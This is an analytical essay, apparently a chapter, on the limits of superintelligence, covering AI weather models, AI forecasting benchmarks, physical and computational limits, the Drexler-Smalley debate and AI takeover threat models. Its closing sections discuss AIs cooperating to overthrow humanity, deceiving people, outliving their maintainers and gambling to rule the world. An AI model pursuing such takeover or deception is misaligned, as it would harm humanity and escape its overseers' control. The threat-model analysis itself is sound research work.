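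Vonich and Hakim then tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on decades of past weather. Using recorded weather from 2020, they searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would have made GraphCast's forecasts match what happened. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and across 732 starting times they reduced the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the corrected forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than the uncorrected ones at 33 days.

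Vonich and Hakim already knew the outcome when they searched for better starting conditions, so they showed that much better ones exist, but not that anyone could find them in time to make a forecast. The corrections also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When they put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The result is still meaningful because they checked the forecasts against the real atmosphere, not against another run of the model.

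They suggest that errors in small gusts may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a more conservative interpretation, in which the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, and forecasters can predict its large, slowly changing patterns further ahead. GraphCast's grid squares were about 100 km across in this experiment, so even a perfect forecast from it couldn't show whether a thunderstorm would hit a particular street.

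AI weather models also lack the real butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they do not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The one-hour version came closest to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

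Using less detail therefore made the forecasts better. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the models learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without tracking the small motions, whose errors would grow quickly. This amounts to describing the weather with a smaller *k* in the horizon formula. An intelligent forecaster can gain a lot this way, and it is much easier than measuring everything a thousand times better.

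Scientists have also underestimated such methods. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. Current models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today and see what happened next, whereas neural networks learn general patterns. So a limit on one method may not apply to a better one. The two-week limit rests on firmer physics than that estimate did, and nobody has yet found a way to use Vonich and Hakim's starting conditions in real time.

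### Planning years ahead

Societies are harder to study than the weather because nobody knows the equations that govern them, or whether they are chaotic in the strict sense. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, think societies are unpredictable enough that extra intelligence would help an engineer much more than a chief executive.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run by an AI and the other by a human with AI engineers and advisers. The human's advisers can simulate the effects of a decision and explain why it should increase sales. The AI chief executive can do better only if there are good strategies that nobody can explain this way and that pay off only after years of trusting the AI. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies exist outside games like chess.

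They also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, and the AI learns only after the last step whether it did well, the chance of useful feedback falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, an AI gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Trainers can partly avoid this problem by rewarding progress along the way, if they can recognise it.

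One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that scientists and engineers need long-term plans too, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Another commenter points out that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that humans can't match. A company can also succeed over ten years without a ten-year forecast, by using feedback to make a slightly better decision every week. Barak and Edelman could reply that a human with AI advisers would make the same weekly decisions, but that depends on whether the human can keep up. If the advisers have new advice every minute, waiting for a person to read and approve it could be a serious handicap.

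Research on human experts also raises doubts about prediction. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots become skilled, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts often don't. The first group face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but an intelligence analyst may never find out.

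In some fields there may be nothing to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala also cites, argue that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. But they say that in war, as in poker, skill helps despite the luck.

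Sotala accepts that there are limits to prediction but doubts that humans are near them. His main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. (Another account of the research compares 300 days with 60.) The superforecasters weren't specialists in most of the subjects and had no secret information, so their advantage must have come largely from how they used public information. Ordinary forecasters therefore can't have been close to the limit of what is predictable.

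Sotala expects AI to go further because human working memory is so small. Klein estimates that people imagining how a situation will develop can handle only about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. He also notes that weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, so a more capable mind might be able to make predictions in fields that look hopeless to us.

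More variables don't always improve predictions, though. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on each of more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, but they had the outcomes at 15 for only some of the families. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions for the rest using *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The best models scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. Simple models with four variables did almost as well.

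This suggests that a file on every citizen wouldn't necessarily make society predictable, but it doesn't prove that the outcomes were unpredictable in principle. A few thousand families is a small sample for finding patterns among thousands of variables, and surveys miss a great deal. A superintelligence with everybody's messages and bank records would have much better data, though it still wouldn't know about a factory closure that nobody had decided on yet.

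### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters, at least on ordinary questions about whether an event will happen by a certain date. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

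The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced that AI probably had, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

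Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because the institute compared improving machines with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters led the machines in each of four quarterly head-to-head tournaments up to mid-2025, though one of those leads could have been chance. The models have improved since then.

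Another criticism concerns questions that people also bet on, for which ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. A program that just copied the price would have looked like one of the best forecasters in the world. Market prices may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or forecasters may not yet be good enough to beat them.

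Some people do make money by betting against markets with AI's help. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of a forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. But this was among the best returns in the site's history, and with so many people betting, somebody was bound to be very lucky. FutureSearch, a company with its own AI forecaster, had made about 6% on $100,000 since June, a respectable return but little evidence of superhuman foresight.

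Much of the machines' success seems to come from doing more work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who collaborates with an AI company writes that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks AI's judgement is still generally worse than a human's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when they don't have time to look things up.

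Matching superforecasters is still far from superintelligence, and these results can't show how much better than the best humans a forecaster could be. The tournaments also mostly ask what will happen, whereas a strategist needs to know what would happen under each of her plans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls these conditional forecasts and reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, people who go to hospital are more likely to die within a month than people who don't, but staying at home wouldn't save them. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that they were preparing a test to find out.

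## Whether superintelligence would mean godlike powers

Some people who call a superintelligence "godlike" mean that it would literally know everything and be able to do anything. Others mean that it could do whatever the laws of physics allow. The weakest meaning is that its achievements would look like magic to us, as a video call would have looked to a medieval farmer. Premise 4, the claim that a superintelligence would be close to all-knowing and all-powerful, requires the first meaning or something close to the second, both of which are much stronger than the third.

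Hardly anyone writing about the subject defends literal omniscience or omnipotence. Genewein and colleagues reject both for ASI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) rejects them even for an optimal reasoner, which would still have to run experiments and could lose an unbalanced game. But he notes that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes assume the process would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting mind as omniscient or perfectly rational. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not know, disputes a popular version of omniscience in which the machine can answer any question we think of asking.

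Deutsch comes closest to defending mastery of physics. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that anything the laws of nature don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge. He says this about people as well as machines, though, and that knowledge may be very hard to get.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do things that look like magic. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, doubts that it could do them quickly. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at or near the maximum.

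### How far away the physical limits are

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would bind any superintelligence: fundamental physics, the pace of real-world events, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete information, computational complexity and the limits of logic. Under physics they name four laws. Nothing can send a signal faster than light. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

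*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Bremermann's limit is the most computing that a given mass could do in a second, and the Bekenstein bound is the most information that could fit into a space of a given size and energy.

The table uses standard formulas to estimate how far the human brain is from each limit. It assumes that a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, erases about one bit per operation, and stores about 10¹⁶ bits. All of these assumptions are very uncertain.

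| Limit | Physical maximum | Human brain | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 300,000 km a second | 0.12 km a second in the fastest nerves | 2.5 million times |
| Landauer's principle, at body temperature | 3 × 10²⁰ bits erased per joule | 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule | 7 million times |
| Bremermann's limit | 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | About 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram | 10³⁵ times |
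| Bekenstein bound, for an object like a brain | 10⁴² bits | 10¹⁶ bits | 10²⁶ times |

Nobody expects to build a computer near Bremermann's limit, which counts the machine's entire mass as usable energy, but even the smaller gaps are in the millions. Kelly is right that physical quantities such as temperature and speed have limits, but this doesn't show that the limits are close to us. Yudkowsky makes this point in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) with the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect anyone from it.

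These figures describe hardware, and a million times more computing power may bring much less than a million times more ability. The speed of light would also limit a very fast mind more than it limits us. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human. If parts of that mind were spread across the planet, they would have to work rather independently.

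### Where an intelligence explosion would stop

The idea of unlimited intelligence comes partly from the mathematics of recursive self-improvement. In a common model, an AI's ability *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ,

where *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord describes a simple example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers themselves, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After

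2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

they are infinitely fast.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that any real process could do this, because each round of improvement probably needs some minimum time. If no round can take less than a day, only a limited number of rounds fit into four years, and each adds a limited amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but he expects it to level off eventually. A simple equation for levelling off is

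d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*.

Growth is nearly exponential while *A* is small and stops when *A* reaches *K*.

The equation doesn't determine how large *K* is. Ord lists several things that could keep it far below the limit set by physics. The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but only one is nearby, so a mind that needed the resources of many stars would have to wait a very long time. An explosion could therefore end far above human ability but still far below mastery of physics.

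An infinite score can be less impressive than it sounds. If a machine is scored by how many tasks it completes per failure, one that gets 99% of its tasks right scores about 100, one that gets 99.9% right scores about 1,000, and one that never fails scores infinity. Ord points out that a measure like this can go to infinity just because a machine has become perfectly reliable at a fairly narrow range of tasks.

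### Time, matter and missing information

Real-world experiments take as long for a superintelligence as for us, unless it can replace them with simulations. Kelly points out that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, but the omission is often harmless. As *The Structure of Opacity* explains, physicists can work out the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In medicine, it is much harder to know what a simulation can leave out. According to the essay, only about 600 of roughly 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment, and we usually can't tell beforehand which of the rest have a cure that someone could deduce and which will need long trials.

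Human industry is still far from the limits on rearranging matter. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. But intelligence can't remove the energy requirements of very large projects. Genewein and colleagues say an ASI might not manage to build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures that captures most of a star's light. Taking the Earth apart for materials would require about 2 × 10³² joules to overcome the planet's gravity, which is as much energy as the Sun emits in a week, or as much sunlight as reaches the Earth in 40 million years.

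Missing information would limit a superintelligence too. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which rules out long-range forecasts of chaotic systems, and some facts have left no trace. If a species of beetle died out before anyone collected it and none of its DNA survives, a superintelligence might design a plausible beetle but couldn't know whether it was the right one. A forecast can also change what it predicts, as when a published market forecast moves the market.

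People are far from using all the information they already have. Galileo recorded Neptune in his notebooks in 1612 and 1613 but took it for a star, and astronomers didn't discover the planet until 1846. A mind that examined every old record carefully would probably find many more missed discoveries like this.

### Hard problems and impossible ones

Some problems take a computer far too long to solve, and there are others that no computer can solve, however long it runs. Computer scientists put a yes-or-no problem in the class P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that for some problems, answers can be checked quickly but no method always finds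 them quickly. If the experts are right, even a superintelligence won't find such a method.

The standard example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and with 1,000 cities the number of routes has more than 2,500 digits. If P and NP are different, no method can find the shortest route quickly for every list. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem and proved it was the shortest. Their methods used the structure of the problem to avoid trying most of the routes. And a route 1% longer than the shortest would be good enough for a delivery company.

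Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that these are often worst-case limits and that approximate solutions often work well. So a proof that P and NP are different would seldom settle whether a machine could do a particular job, because it would guarantee only that some cases are hard, and the job might not involve those cases.

Arguments from computational hardness often overlook that an AI could beat humans without optimizing perfectly. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an AI could not optimize a realistic goal because it would have to evaluate too many possible outcomes. A situation with only 300 yes-or-no variables has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Heylighen concludes that the usual scenario of an AI seeking power for the sake of some other goal doesn't apply to real intelligences. But chess also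 has too many positions to evaluate, and engines beat humans by looking at a tiny fraction of them. Humans face the same problem when they make plans. Heylighen's argument is good evidence only against perfect optimization.

Hardness probably does matter for encryption. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If every guess erased just one bit at room temperature, Landauer's principle implies that trying them all would use trillions of times more energy than the Sun will emit in its lifetime. A superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or get the key from someone who had it. Nobody has proved that commonly used ciphers have no such flaw.

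Logic sets absolute limits on what any computer program can work out. The halting problem is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop, and no program can solve it for every case. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. These results rule out literal omniscience for any mind that works by computation, but they would rarely limit it in practice. A programmer can't have a tool that checks every possible program, but she can write her own programs so that it is easy to prove they will stop.

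Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't easily tell us whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. No known law of physics forbids a human body that repairs itself indefinitely, but there may be no practical way to make one, and a superintelligence might not find it if there is. *The Structure of Opacity* adds that no general procedure can determine whether a problem has a shortcut, so the only way to find out is often to look for one.

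### Physics from a falling apple

A more concrete dispute is how much a superintelligence could work out without new experiments. *That Alien Message* is a well-known argument that it could work out a great deal. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second for about seven weeks, and the resulting 4,194,304 bits turn out to be a picture of objects in a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the third, physicists have a good theory of that universe's laws. Much later, humans deceive the rather slow beings who are sending the pictures and take control of technology in their world.

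Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, and would be seriously considering it, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The story's humans have advantages besides intelligence. They start with centuries of mathematics and physics, and they have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the senders, a speed advantage of about 60 billion times.

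The computational physicist titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, tried to work out what a mind could learn from the apple. From two or three frames it might guess that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space and that its speed is changing. But it couldn't see that masses attract each other. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the apples' acceleration is about ten times too low, because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass, but this hardly affects the argument.)

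Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. To explain their fall by attraction, the machine would have to assume an off-camera object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It would be simpler to assume that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers needed very precise measurements, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century that Newton's theory couldn't explain. titotal then reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

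Several commenters on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple*, a copy of the post, reply that titotal treats the machine too much like a human physicist. One suggests using AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, as a guide instead. AIXI starts by giving some weight to every computable hypothesis, and halves that weight for each extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. It therefore gives some weight to general relativity before it sees any apple, as it does to many absurd theories. If Yudkowsky only means that general relativity would get some weight, his claim is trivially true of AIXI.

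The stronger claim is that general relativity would get a good deal of weight, but three webcam frames would do little to increase its weight. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same pictures, so the pictures would barely change the ratio between their weights. If one theory takes 100 fewer bits to describe, it starts with about 10³⁰ times as much weight as the other and keeps that lead.

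The commenters disagree about which theory is simpler. One argues that Einstein's equations are very short for a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as we find flat geometry. titotal answers that general relativity is a natural idea only to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. Another commenter points out that the laws of physics are a small part of what AIXI has to describe, because its hypothesis must also include a camera, a planet and an apple before it can predict a single pixel.

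If an ideal reasoner of this kind lives in a deterministic world and predicts each bit by a weighted vote of the hypotheses that still fit the evidence, it can make at most *K* mistakes, where *K* is the length in bits of a true hypothesis's description. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the new bit refutes the hypotheses that won the vote. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, and the true hypothesis always keeps its weight of 2^(−*K*), so more than *K* mistakes would leave less total weight than the true hypothesis has. One commenter reports that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits. If that were the whole description, the reasoner would make at most about 500 mistakes. If describing the camera, planet and apple takes another megabyte, the limit is about eight million.

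That is still very fast by human standards, but it doesn't follow that any machine could learn this quickly, because no computer can run AIXI. AIXI's advantage also holds only on average across all computable worlds, so a more specialized program could do better in one of them. And even an ideal reasoner like AIXI needs evidence and runs experiments to get it. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores whenever it expects to learn something useful.

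titotal seems right about the three frames, and one of Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion declines to defend that part of the claim. But titotal also accepts that a real AI would have far more to work with. It could start with every physics textbook, so what matters is how much people have missed in the data they already have. DeepMind's program AlphaFold is encouraging in this respect, because it predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough to save months of laboratory work. However, it learnt from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Kelly's claim that nobody could work out how the whole body functions just by reading the existing literature may still be true.

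### Drexler, Smalley and molecular machines

The humans in Yudkowsky's story take control by getting someone to mix proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines, which then build better ones. Such machines are a standard example of near-magical technology. K. Eric Drexler made them famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he called them assemblers. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, says Drexler expected assemblers to build anything with absolute precision, make people almost immortal and open up the solar system for settlement. The article also includes four letters between Drexler and the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, who thought assemblers were impossible.

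Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine building things atom by atom would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules in position and let them react, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

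Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms in a dry environment, with no enzymes or living cells. Each site would carry out about a million reactions a second, whereas a ribosome adds only about 20 building blocks a second.

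In his last letter, Smalley compares this to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. Two molecules will react if an arm presses one against the other, but usually in the wrong way. He says that to guide them properly, the arm would need something very like an enzyme at its tip, and therefore a liquid to work in. He thought very few reactions would work reliably without one.

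His claim that precise chemistry needs a liquid is too strong. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals from gases. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues used the tip of a microscope to swap individual silicon and tin atoms on a surface at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si" with them. Drexler said in a 2004 letter that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water. The letter appears in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. But Smalley's doubt about how many reactions would work reliably is a better objection, and moving a few atoms on a surface doesn't answer it.

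Reliability matters because useful products contain so many atoms. A gram of carbon has about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a device placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram of it. Finishing in an hour would take about 14 trillion devices. Starting from one device, reaching that number would take 44 rounds in which every device builds a copy of itself. If a device has a billion atoms and one placement in a million goes wrong, each copy has about a thousand defects and may not be able to build the next one. Drexler calculated that suitable reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer, which would solve the problem, but nobody has built a system that shows this.

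The New Atlantis claimed in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but physicists continued to raise objections. In *Soft Machines*, published the same year, Richard Jones argued that the surfaces of very small, stiff parts would tend to rearrange themselves, and that the constant jostling of molecules suits the soft, flexible machinery of cells better than tiny gears. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and a committee of the US National Research Council published one in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems might eventually achieve.

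Self-copying molecular machines are possible, because every bacterium is one. We don't yet know whether dry, rigid machines could copy themselves using a much wider range of materials, or how fast. If Smalley was right, a superintelligence with perfect control of molecular machinery would be limited to roughly what living things can make, though that includes redwood trees and human brains. If Drexler was right, it could make far more, but its factories would still need raw materials and energy.

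## How large an advantage would be enough to dominate humanity

People have built empires with technology much cruder than molecular machines, so Premise 3, the claim that an AI's margin in power would be enough to dominate humanity, doesn't depend on whether Drexler or Smalley was right about such machines. The margin needed depends partly on the outcome, because ruling humanity, destroying it and slowly displacing it would take different abilities.

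### Control, destruction and displacement

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage." *Decisive strategic advantage*, an online reference entry, adds that what counts as one depends on the period, because a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale proposes a more concrete test, under which an actor has such an advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, could keep developing its own, and might plausibly choose to do so. It wouldn't have to conquer anyone at first, because its lead would keep growing. The test includes willingness because a weapon that its owner would never use gives little power.

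The United States came close to this position in the late 1940s, when it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. According to pimpale, some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but this never went beyond a planning exercise. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, readers disagree about whether an attack would have worked. One thinks the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might only have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe. If he is right, even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon wasn't decisive. A third reader adds that a government would probably refuse a gamble with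 equal chances of ruling the world and being ruined, but an AI might accept it.

An AI could also wreck civilisation without being able to rule what was left, or even to survive the disaster. This would take less power than controlling humanity. Some writers set the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. Several governments already have enough nuclear weapons to kill that many people, although none could rule the world. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people mistakenly dismiss the danger because they find a rebellious AI implausible. He thinks the main danger is the power that a superintelligence would provide, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, whoever uses them.

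Killing everybody is much harder than killing ten million people, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't show that AI would definitely be able to do it in any of these ways, but they couldn't rule it out either.

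The RAND team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to make that its goal, control the physical systems needed to achieve it, persuade or deceive people along the way, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. The process would also take time, giving people a chance to respond. Ruling humanity may be easier than exterminating it in one respect, because a ruler can ignore a few thousand people on a remote island as long as they pose no threat.

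Humans could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies have had to take some account of people's interests because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, they have less reason to do so, and any company or country that insists on keeping humans in charge loses ground to its competitors. In this account, no AI has to seek power or be smarter than the best humans. It only has to be good and cheap enough that people keep choosing it, though this would have to happen across most of the economy.

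### No smarter than humans, but very numerous

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs could defeat humanity by force without being any smarter than humans. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and supposes for the sake of argument that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. He then estimates how many there would be.

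His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it for a while. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computation could therefore run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies each working for a year.

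That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation. He says we would worry if a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and that we should worry about AIs for the same reason.

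Both of his inputs are guesses. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the central estimate in the report he relies on, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If he had used her figure and left the other unchanged, he would have got 30 million copies. His figure for training is far above what any company has used so far. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would run copies for only

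5 × 10²⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹² seconds,

which is about 160,000 copies for a year.

Amodei's forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* implies a much higher figure. He expects that by about 2027, the computers that train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at those speeds would do the work of 20 million to 200 million people, if they never had to wait for anything. Some of the difference between 160,000 and 200 million comes from the expected growth of data centres, and some from uncertainty about how much computation human-level work requires.

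A large workforce doesn't automatically control a large share of the world's resources. One estimate in the discussion of Grace's 2014 guide is that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that even this would give the team only a modest share of total output. The gain would bring the team to $10 trillion, while the world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year. A thousandfold gain would bring it to $1 trillion, less than half of what the world's armed forces spend each year.

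Another reader answers that the team wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal resources or concentrate on the most important ones. Christiano thinks someone would more likely confiscate the assets of a company that rich. But he allows that if AI research capacity quickly became worth more than nearly everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

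Karnofsky agrees that people could switch off the servers, but he doubts this would stop a large population of AIs for long. Others object that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

This is true only if the AIs are all on the same side. Suppose a hostile system runs on 1% of the world's AI hardware, and equally capable systems on the other 99% help people resist it. The hostile system is outnumbered 99 to 1. If half of the others join it, the two sides are about equal. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends at least as much on his assumption that the AIs cooperate as on how many of them there are.

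### A lead too wide to contest

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become far more capable than humans, as well as more numerous. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, argues that computers have enormous advantages over brains in basic operations, and that these will remain once AI can do everything the smartest humans can. Computers are faster and can have much larger working memories, and AI already writes text and code far more quickly than people do. If this is right, an AI would soon pass any plausible threshold for domination, whether that is a tenfold advantage or a ten-thousandfold one. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would need all of this lead to dominate humanity.

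A commenter on *The Problem* objects that the argument is much less simple if AIs that are about as good as humans at programming, research and computer security come several years before a vastly superhuman one. The superhuman AI would then arrive in a world that the earlier AIs had already changed. People might have used the earlier AIs to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. They might also have handed over so much work to them that nobody could manage without AI, which would make a takeover easier.

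The speed of progress also affects the size of the lead. pimpale explains that when Bostrom developed his concept, some prominent writers expected AI to be an explicitly written program that might go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, leaving its rivals decades behind. Today's language models need lengthy training, so the same change would probably take months or years. Several projects could then improve at the same time, with none far ahead.

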